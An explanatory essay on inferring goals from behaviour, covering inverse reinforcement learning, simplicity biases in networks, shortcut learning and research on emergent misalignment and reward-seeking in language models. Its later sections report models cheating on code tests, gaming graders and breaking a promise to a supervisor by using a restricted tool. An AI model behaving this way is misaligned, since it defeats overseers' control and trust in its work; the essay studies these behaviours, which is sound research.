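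Inverse reinforcement learning makes this into an algorithm. A computer observes behaviour and infers a reward function under which that behaviour would earn a high total score. The function scores each action in each situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who argued for this approach in 2000 on the grounds that a reward function is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a list of what to do in every situation.

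### Predicting people with scripts

Sometimes we can predict people without positing any goals. A driver doesn't need to know where a pedestrian is going or why, only that pedestrians wait for the green light and then cross. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, tested whether a computer could predict behaviour using scripts of this kind. Their method, ROTE, works as follows:

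1. Show a language model what somebody has done so far, and ask it for many short Python programs that would behave in the same way.
2. Give each program a prior weight equal to the probability of the language model writing it.
3. Multiply that weight by the probability of the observed actions under the program, allowing for occasional slips.
4. Run the most probable programs from the current situation, and predict the action with the most weight behind it.

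Suppose we allow a 10% chance of a slip and there are six possible actions. The action a program predicts then has a probability of 0.9, and each of the other five has a probability of 0.02. A program that gets one action wrong therefore has its weight cut by a factor of 45 relative to one that gets it right, though it can still recover.

Jha and colleagues used a small grid world where a player walks around and moves coloured blocks. They wrote ten programs for the player, such as "patrol the walls clockwise" and "bring the green blocks to a corner", and had ten people act out the same ten behaviours. They also used a household simulator, in which agents run by language models did chores and ROTE had to predict which of 19 tools an agent would use next. The table gives each method's best result with three fairly small language models. The last column is one divided by the number of possible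 actions.

| Whose behaviour | ROTE's scripts | Asking a language model directly | Inferring goals and beliefs | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten programs, several steps ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
| People, several steps ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Household agents, next tool | 54% | 33% | 5% | 5% |

The scripts clearly predicted best, and they also did better than a neural network trained to imitate the behaviour. Given 20 steps of a player's behaviour on one map, ROTE predicted the player's next ten actions on another map better than the other methods, without generating new programs.

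However, this is weak evidence against positing minds. The method that inferred goals and beliefs did about as well as random guessing on people and household agents, and it scored zero with two of the three language models. Those two models probably couldn't run the method properly, so its failure shows little about how well goals and beliefs would predict behaviour if a stronger model inferred them.

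In a more informative comparison, Jha and colleagues asked 25 people to predict what the players would do next. On average, ROTE was about as accurate as the people. It did better on repetitive behaviour, such as walking up and down, but worse on goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Unlike ROTE, the people had seen three earlier runs by the same player, which may explain part of their advantage. Even so, a script seems to be the better explanation for routines, and a goal for behaviour that changes with the obstacles.

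Shorter programs also tended to predict better. Jha and colleagues point out that their calculation does not explicitly penalize length. But they asked the language model for concise code, and the prior multiplies the probabilities of a program's pieces, which usually makes long programs less probable.

### People and language models at rock-paper-scissors

A program that describes people well may describe another kind of agent badly. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this with rock-paper-scissors in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. They used records of 411 people who each played up to 300 rounds against one of 15 bots, and had four language models play the same bots under similar instructions. A player who detects a bot's habits can beat it much more often than chance.

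Wang and colleagues then searched for programs that predict each player's next move. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly revises programs, building on those that score best. The score combined accuracy on unseen games with an estimate of how hard the program is for a programmer to understand. For each player, they selected the simplest program whose accuracy was close to the best.

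All the selected programs learn which moves have worked well and record what the opponent does, but they differ in how detailed that record is.

| Player | Record of the opponent's moves | Numbers in the record | Win rate against the simpler kind of bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | How often it plays each move | 3 | |
| GPT OSS 120B | How often it plays each move | 3 | Lower than people's |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | How often each move follows each other move | 9 | Higher than people's |
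| GPT 5.1 | A more detailed record of the same kind | 27 | Higher than people's |

Suppose a bot keeps repeating rock, paper, scissors in that order. A player who only counts moves finds that each comes up a third of the time, which doesn't help predict the next one. A player with the nine-number record soon notices that paper always follows rock. The program for people can still learn to beat this bot, since it also remembers which of its own replies won after each pair of moves. In the experiment, the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 found the bots' patterns much sooner than people did, although people reached a similar win rate in the end.

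The program for people predicted each language model's moves less well than that model's own program did, and the models' programs predicted people's moves less well than the program for people did. Wang and colleagues readjusted every program's numerical settings for each new player, so the mismatch must come from the structure of the programs. But the programs for the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 were nearly interchangeable. Someone who assumed these models play like people would therefore have underestimated them.

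Wang and colleagues claim only that these programs are hypotheses that fit, not that any player uses them. The program for people describes an average, and an expert might keep a more detailed record. Even so, it makes sense to treat all of these players as agents that want to win. But the assumption that the agent is human-like fails for the language models.

### Two opposite mistakes about machines

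A machine may also have an ability even if it doesn't work like a person. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish anthropomorphic bias, attributing human qualities to a language model without good reason, from anthropocentric bias, holding it to human standards without good reason. They think researchers have worried so much about anthropomorphic bias that they have neglected anthropocentric bias.

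Millière and Rathkopf call one form of anthropocentric bias mechanistic chauvinism. A mechanistic chauvinist would deny that a language model can really add if it gets correct sums by a general method that no person uses. Millière and Rathkopf reply that we should ask how general the method is. A strange method that works for every pair of numbers is competence at addition, but a giant table of memorised sums isn't, because it has no answer for a sum that isn't in the table.

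Two different programs can compute the same function, giving the same output for every input, and then preferring the human-like one can't improve predictions. The preference helps only when the programs give different outputs for new inputs and the human-like one is more likely to be right. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted objects by colour number in a ConceptARC puzzle. The stronger objection to this rule is that it gave the wrong answer on the new grid, not that it was strange.

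The other form is to assume that every failure shows a lack of ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study that tested whether language models can distinguish "every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "every child have studied". The models often did worse when researchers asked them to pick the better sentence than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to each. Answering a question about grammar is an extra task, and failing at it doesn't show that a model can't track grammar. In another case, people seemed to handle deeply nested sentences better than language models did, but the people had received training and feedback while the models had received no examples. Given a few examples, the models did as well as people or better.

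Millière and Rathkopf accept that research on machines has to begin with human abilities, since those are the ones we know, but they want researchers to revise this starting point as they learn how the machines work.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

When the agent is a person, assuming a human-like mind is obviously right. But we may still want to know what that person wants, and simplicity turns out to be a poor guide to this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's behaviour as a policy π, which gives an action for every situation. They split it into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A split fits if

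$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose Ana plays chess well but tends to overlook bishops. All five splits in the table predict the same moves in every position.

| What Ana wants | How she chooses a move | How to help her |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Looks for winning moves, but overlooks bishops | Warn her about the bishop |
| To lose | Plans as if she wanted the opposite of what she wants, and overlooks bishops | Help her to lose |
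| Nothing | Makes these particular moves whatever she wants | It makes no difference |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Picks the move she wants most | Leave her alone |
| To avoid the moves she makes | Picks the move she wants least | Stop her from making them |

Watching Ana play more games can't settle the matter, because the problem remains even if the observer knows what she would do in every position. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any reward function, there is a planner that turns it into her policy. An observer who can't rule out any goal also has no safe way to act, because whatever it does, it falls short of the best behaviour under some goal by at least half the largest shortfall possible under any goal.

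With other problems of this kind, a preference for short programs usually helps. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that here it doesn't:

1. Running a planner on a reward function produces the policy, so no split can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. To turn that program into one of the last three splits in the table takes only a few more bits, such as those for "wants nothing".
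3. So these absurd splits are among the shortest that fit.

The argument assumes a programming language in which a few basic operations, such as picking the option with the highest score, have short programs. It would fail in a language rigged to encode the sensible split as a single 0, but someone would have to know that split already to design the language. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

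Reversing Ana's goal adds almost nothing to the program's length either. Given a sensible split, we can put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function, and the two signs cancel out. Even the minus signs may add no length, since "pick the lowest score" is as short as "pick the highest score", and "lose" is as short as "win". A learner that relied on length alone would have little basis for helping Ana win rather than lose.

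### Whether the sensible split could be the shortest

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible split is longer than the absurd ones, mainly because it has to say which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy only has to contain the prices, while the split also has to contain how much the digits changed each price. People from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about what counts as rational, which suggests that the policy alone doesn't determine which choices are mistakes or how large they are.

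One reply is that the sensible split might be the shortest way to produce the policy. Suppose the shortest program for Ana's moves runs her real planner on her real wish to win, and takes 10,000 bits. The split in which she wants nothing must then contain those same 10,000 bits plus a few more. Human biases are complicated, so every split will be long, but we can't infer from this which one is shortest.

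The reply adds that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would also show that simplicity is useless in physics, because we can split the history of the universe absurdly too, by putting every event into the starting conditions and having laws that change nothing. Few people accept that conclusion about physics.

But physicists can tolerate some ambiguity that a helper can't. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes identical predictions. No data will ever change their relative probability, but this doesn't matter in practice because physicists can use either theory to make predictions. Two splits of Ana's behaviour also make identical predictions, yet one implies that we should warn her about the bishop and the other that we should keep quiet.

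The reply weakens the argument that the absurd splits are shorter than the sensible one, but it doesn't address the reversed goal, which is still about as short as the real one. The shortest program for a person may also not contain anything we would recognise as a goal and a planner. ROTE's scripts are close to the split in which Ana wants nothing, since they describe what someone will do but not the purpose of doing it. They can predict the person's next move well without giving a robot any information about how to help.

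### Assumptions about how people plan

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what others want, so they must share such assumptions, which probably makes the problem hard to notice. "She wants to win but missed the bishop" sounds as simple to us as "a witch did it", because we already have the concepts needed to understand it.

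A common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that people are noisily rational, so that they usually choose the best action but sometimes slip:

$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta Q(a)}$$

Here Q(a) is how well action a serves the person's goals, and β is how reliably they choose well. If β is 1 and two actions have values of 3 and 1, the person picks the worse one about 12% of the time. This model accounts for random mistakes but not systematic ones. If Ana keeps losing pieces to bishops, the learner will start to infer that she likes losing pieces to bishops. Armstrong and Mindermann consider more flexible methods promising, ones that start from noisy rationality and then adjust the planner to fit a person's regular mistakes.

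Even if we knew exactly how someone plans, we couldn't fully recover their goals. Suppose we give a walker five extra points for entering a park and take five away for leaving it. Every route home that passes through the park gains and loses the same amount, so the best route stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general rule. Give each state s any number Φ(s), and let β now stand for how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. Adding

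$$\Phi(s) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

to the reward for each action, where s′ is the next state, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Over a whole journey, each later Φ cancels against the one before it, so every plan from the same starting point gains the same total. Unlike the problem with Ana, this one can largely go away if we see the person act in enough different environments.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a more cautious approach. It examines which actions an AI system could still take in a new situation, given what its behaviour so far leaves open about how it models the world, rather than settling on one explanation of that behaviour.

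Another option is to look at how a person or a program reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were even stronger. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and believe from the cards that she is ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe from his confidence that he is ahead. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it calls when its estimate of the chance that it has the better hand is above one half based on the cards, or below one half based on Bob's behaviour.

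But that works only if the variable with "card estimate" in its name actually estimates the strength of the cards, and nothing in a human brain is labeled that way. With a real Alice, we would probably watch what she did when she already knew Bob's hand, and interpret her behavior using the same assumptions about people that we were trying to avoid.

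## What trained networks learn when several rules fit

A neural network is a program with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, researchers usually start with random parameters and change them in many small steps that reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. Large networks often have more parameters than there are training examples and can reproduce almost any set of answers, so a huge number of different functions would get every training example right. Training ends up at one of these functions without listing them or comparing their lengths.

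A tiny network shows how this can favour some functions over others. It takes two binary digits, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Each of the parameters w₁, w₂ and b can be −1, 0 or 1, which allows 27 settings. In the two examples, the inputs 00 and 01 both give 0. Fifteen settings fit these examples, and together they compute four different functions.

| Function | Output for 10 | Output for 11 | Settings that compute it |
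|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 1 if both digits are 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 if only the first digit is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if the first digit is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we pick one of the fifteen settings at random, we get "always 0" 80% of the time, compared with 25% if we pick one of the four functions at random. This bias toward "always 0" comes from the way parameters turn into functions, and nobody added it deliberately. Similarly, the folding rules in Dingle and colleagues' RNA model made some shapes far more common than others.

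### Functions of seven digits

Mingard, Rees and colleagues did this kind of count on a larger scale in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They used functions that take seven binary digits and output 0 or 1. Seven digits give 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

They first measured a ten-layer network's prior by drawing random parameters 100 million times, without training, and recording which function each setting computed. They estimated each function's complexity by applying Dingle and colleagues' compression method to the string of its 128 outputs. A function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

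This alone wouldn't prove that networks predict well because they prefer simple functions, since some other property could be responsible. Mingard and colleagues therefore tested what happens when the preference is weaker. In one common type of network, the preference weakens as the random starting parameters become more spread out, so they compared a spread of 1, which gives a strong preference, with a spread of 8.

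They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than guessing. The network with the strong preference did much better than guessing when the target was simple. The network with the weakened preference did significantly worse on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex ones. For three of the targets, Mingard and colleagues looked at which functions the networks found from 1,000 random starts. The function that the network with the strong preference found most often was typically simpler than the target, while the other network's functions were typically more complex.

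### Enough to outweigh the numbers

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weakened preference made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is only 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so any one of these simple functions would still come up only about once in 30 trillion random settings.

Simple functions are rare because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. There are about 2²⁰, or a million, times as many functions with 60 bits of complexity as with 40. If each extra bit makes a function half as probable, the two groups have the same total probability. If it takes two extra bits to halve the probability, each 60-bit function is only 1,024 times less probable than each 40-bit one, so the 60-bit functions together are about 1,024 times as probable as the 40-bit functions together.

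The network with the strong preference was close to the first case. It assigned nearly the same total probability to each level of complexity, so the examples could determine the level. The other network was like the second case and nearly always started from something complex.

This shows that complex outputs in these networks aren't more likely overall just because there are more of them, at least for functions of seven digits. That possibility was a worry about the argument from processes that mostly produce simple outputs.

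Mingard and colleagues also tried forbidding functions above a set complexity, using 100 training examples. When this limit was below the target's complexity, the learners usually couldn't fit the examples. The best limit was exactly the target's complexity. As they raised the limit further, a learner that chose at random among the functions that fit made steadily more errors, as we would expect from the error bound, which grows with ln(1/p). The network with the strong preference for simple functions hardly got worse, because it rarely chose complex functions even when they were allowed.

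Training seems to resemble picking a random setting that fits. An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), cites a study that compared the two for many datasets and types of network and found that, to a first approximation, they lead to the same functions with the same probabilities. For the seven-digit functions, multiplying the measured prior by the likelihood also predicted the main trends in what trained networks learned. So the small steps of training seem to matter less here than the number of settings that lead to each function.

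The preference helped only because the targets were simple. Both networks would do equally badly on average over all 2¹²⁸ targets, as would the other learners covered by the no-free-lunch theorems.

### Simple, smooth or flat

Sterkenburg mentions Mingard and colleagues' paper among several recent attempts to understand deep learning with Solomonoff's ideas. Another is Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). Wilson agrees that a flexible learner can do well if it has a "soft" preference for simpler solutions, one that makes complex solutions less likely without excluding them. But he argues that many other kinds of model can have this preference too, and that existing theory already explains why it works. For example, the polynomial with penalised coefficients in Goldblum and colleagues' experiment has such a preference but is not a neural network.

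If so, smoothness or flatness might explain what networks learn, and we might not need program length. A function is smooth if similar inputs usually get the same output. A parameter setting is flat if changing the parameters a little hardly changes the errors.

In the tiny network, flatness and the number of settings go together, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. With w₁ and w₂ at 0 and b at −1, moving any one parameter by one step leaves the function at "always 0". The only setting for "both digits are 1" has w₁ and w₂ at 1 and b at −1, and every such step from there changes the function. We would expect this because when many settings compute the same function, they are more likely to include neighbours.

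Like program length, flatness depends on an arbitrary choice, in this case the scale of the parameters. Multiplying all three of the tiny network's parameters by ten doesn't change its outputs, because only the sign of the sum matters. But adding 0.1 to a parameter now has a tenth of its former effect relative to the sum, so the same function looks flatter.

Mingard and colleagues' experiment doesn't rule out smoothness. Spreading out the starting parameters moves the network into a regime physicists call chaotic, where similar inputs tend to get very different outputs. The network's typical functions therefore become rougher as well as more complex, and either change could explain the extra errors.

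Telling these explanations apart would require targets on which they disagree. The rule "an odd number of 1s" has a very short program but is as rough as a function can be, because changing any one digit always changes the answer. If networks learned it from 64 examples as easily as they learn smooth rules with equally short programs, that would favour program length as the explanation, but if they had much more trouble with it, that would favour smoothness. To test flatness, we could train many networks on the same examples, fix the scale of their parameters, and check whether flat but complex solutions predict new cases better than simple ones that aren't flat.

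### Hospitals and coins

A preference for simple functions helps when the target is the simplest function that fits the examples, but otherwise it can lead a network to learn a rule other than the target that still gets all the training examples right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall two well-known cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues reported that a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray instead of signs of the disease. Researchers call a feature like this a shortcut. It can work well if pneumonia is far more common at some hospitals than at others. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, and 90% of those from one show pneumonia but only 10% of those from the other do. A network that uses only the hospital to decide is then right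 90% of the time, both on the training images and on new images from the same two hospitals. It would fail at a third hospital, or if the two hospitals began to have similar rates of pneumonia.

The hospital was probably simpler to detect than pneumonia, since X-rays from one machine tend to share the same borders, markings and brightness, while pneumonia can look different in every patient. But this is an explanation after the fact. We could test it by training the same kind of network on each task separately and seeing which one it learns from fewer examples. We could also train a network on images made so that both features perfectly predict the label, then change one feature at a time and see which change affects the network's answers.

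Langosco and colleagues described the second case in 2022, an agent that plays a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

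"Go right" and "go to the coin" lead to the same place in every training level, so practice on those levels could not distinguish the two rules. The designers intended the agent to go to the coin, and a person would probably guess this because coins in games are there to be collected. The agent had not learned this about coins. It could also ignore the coin entirely, which suggests that "go right" was the simpler rule for it. But if it had learned to go to the coin, we could just as easily have said that heading for one bright object is simpler than finding a way through a whole level. Unless we decide beforehand how to measure simplicity, calling the learned rule simpler doesn't explain why the agent learned it.

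An obvious remedy for this failure is to put the coin somewhere else in some of the levels. If an agent that always runs right misses the coin in one level out of ten, it loses a tenth of its rewards, so going to the coin scores higher in training than always running right. Other rules would still fit, such as "go to anything yellow and round", but once somebody thinks of such a rule, they can change the levels to rule it out too.

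### Narrow training and broad changes

Language models can also learn a much wider rule than their trainers meant to teach. OpenAI describes a growing body of research in which models trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also behaved badly in unrelated settings. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

At least two rules fit examples of insecure code: "write insecure code when somebody asks for code" and "behave badly in general". Both produce insecure code for every coding request. A question about health would distinguish them, but the training examples contain no such questions.

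The general rule may be simpler for these models, even though the narrow rule sounds simpler in English because it covers fewer situations. The models have already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including writing by and about careless and malicious people. Learning the general rule may only require making such a character more likely, while learning the narrow rule also requires specifying when to stop. If so, the general rule is like the witch explanation, which seems elaborate but takes only a few extra bits when the learner already has a program for the witch's mind.

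This explanation is plausible, but the broad change in behaviour is not itself evidence that the general rule is simpler. A better test would be to train the same model towards each rule, using extra examples of good behaviour outside coding to produce the narrow one, and compare how much its parameters have to change. If the general rule fitted the coding examples equally well with a smaller change, we could call it simpler for that model.

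The same tendency to go from a few examples to a general character can produce good behaviour as well as bad. OpenAI reports gains in good behaviour that extended beyond the areas used in training and persisted when the model was under pressure to behave badly.

Many motives can fit the same examples of behaviour. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training determines less about a model's motives than about its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann raised this problem about Ana's chess, but it could also be useful here. If several motives would earn the same reward, a trainer might be able to steer the model towards a good one, even in an environment that rewards something harmful.

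### Pleasing the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a language model's work, for example by running tests on its code. If the grader rewards what the developers want, then "do what the developers want" and "do what the grader rewards" both fit the training, because they lead to the same actions. Højmark and colleagues call a model a reward-seeker to the extent that it follows the second rule. High scores alone don't show that a model is a reward-seeker, since it can get them without representing the grader at all.

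Simply telling a model in its prompt that the grader wants something different doesn't separate the rules reliably. The model may not believe it, or may recognise the test and do whatever it thinks the real evaluator wants to see. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training:

1. Choose two incompatible ways to do a task. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a "for" loop or with a more compact form called a comprehension.
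2. Write many fake articles, papers and textbooks that say the grader rewards comprehensions and the developers prefer loops. Train a copy of the model on them.
3. Train another copy on documents that say the opposite.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions.

Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the result as

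$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where f is the feature, here comprehensions. The first rate is for the copy that believes the grader G wants f and the developers D don't, and the second is for the other copy. If the first copy uses comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. If the model sided with the developers, the gap would be negative. If all this reading about comprehensions merely put them on the model's mind, both rates would go up and the gap would stay about the same.

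Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. They used three coding style choices and averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, though the amount varied by task. When the documents set users, developers and a fictional EU law against each other, with no grader involved, the gaps changed comparatively little. So the model wasn't just becoming more obedient to any authority it had read about.

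In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

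The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it read any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing the task didn't make this version much less honest. Its behaviour changed when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, which suggests that it would keep promises mainly where it expected a reward. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents also made both versions somewhat more honest just by discussing honesty so much, but this wouldn't explain the difference between the columns.

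Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose preferences they knew more about. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests of its code. This version's grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The gap changed far less in a cheating version of another model, Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly. Højmark and colleagues also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

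This is good evidence about which rule the late version of o3 follows, since the two rules gave different answers and the experimenters controlled what it believed. But it doesn't measure which rule is simpler. There are also other candidates. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

The result may not hold for every model either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The two models differ in many ways, including how they were trained, so we can't tell from one failed replication which difference matters. But the failure is evidence against the idea that any training with an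 automatic grader produces a reward-seeker.

### What variety repairs

Moving the coin works because it makes an agent that always runs right lose reward. Højmark and colleagues doubt that the same remedy would work on reward-seeking. If we change the tasks, a model that correctly works out what each new grader rewards will still score highly on all of them. Reward-seeking and the intended rule lead to different behaviour only where the grader rewards something the developers don't want, and there training favours reward-seeking.

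More variety in the training environments might even make reward-seeking more likely. If 10,000 practice attempts all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can get as much practice as a general strategy. If we divide the attempts evenly among 100 environments, each such trick gets at most 100 attempts, while a strategy that works everywhere can improve through all 10,000.

Description length supports a similar argument. Suppose each environment needs its own local trick, which takes 50 bits to describe, while a general strategy takes 500 bits plus 10 bits to apply it to each environment. For ten environments, the tricks take 500 bits and the strategy takes 600, but for 100 environments, the tricks take 5,000 and the strategy only 1,500. So which rule is simplest depends on how varied the training is, even if the description language stays the same.

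*Physics of RL* turns the first of these arguments into a mathematical model. In this model, each attempt either involves reasoning about the reward or relies on tricks specific to one environment. Both approaches improve with practice, the improvement partly carries over to other environments, and training makes the more successful approach more common. If reasoning about the reward has some advantage at the start and carries over at least as well as the tricks do, it takes over once there are enough different environments. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments are needed.

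The essay presents these as toy assumptions and reports no experiments on real language models. One assumption, that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that reasons about the reward, is probably false. A commenter adds that reasoning about the reward might have to rely on local skills anyway. In that case, this reasoning would be extra work in every environment, and training should remove it. Another commenter points out that a drive specific to one environment might make the best strategy there easier to notice.

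The argument also applies to more than reward-seeking. Arithmetic carries over to many environments too, as one of the comments notes, and so does trying to do what the user wants. Variety in environments should favour all of these over narrow tricks. It favours reward-seeking over good intentions only where graders make mistakes that a model can exploit.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common, and tests it on several training setups and models. Arguments about why a trait spreads have mostly been qualitative so far, and such measurements would let researchers compare and test those arguments.

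Another kind of remedy is to change which rules fit the examples. In inoculation prompting, the trainer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on the tests. The rule "follow instructions" then fits the cheating just as well as "cheat whenever it helps", and a model that learns the first rule can behave well once the instruction is removed. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial solution because models trained this way can still generalise badly.
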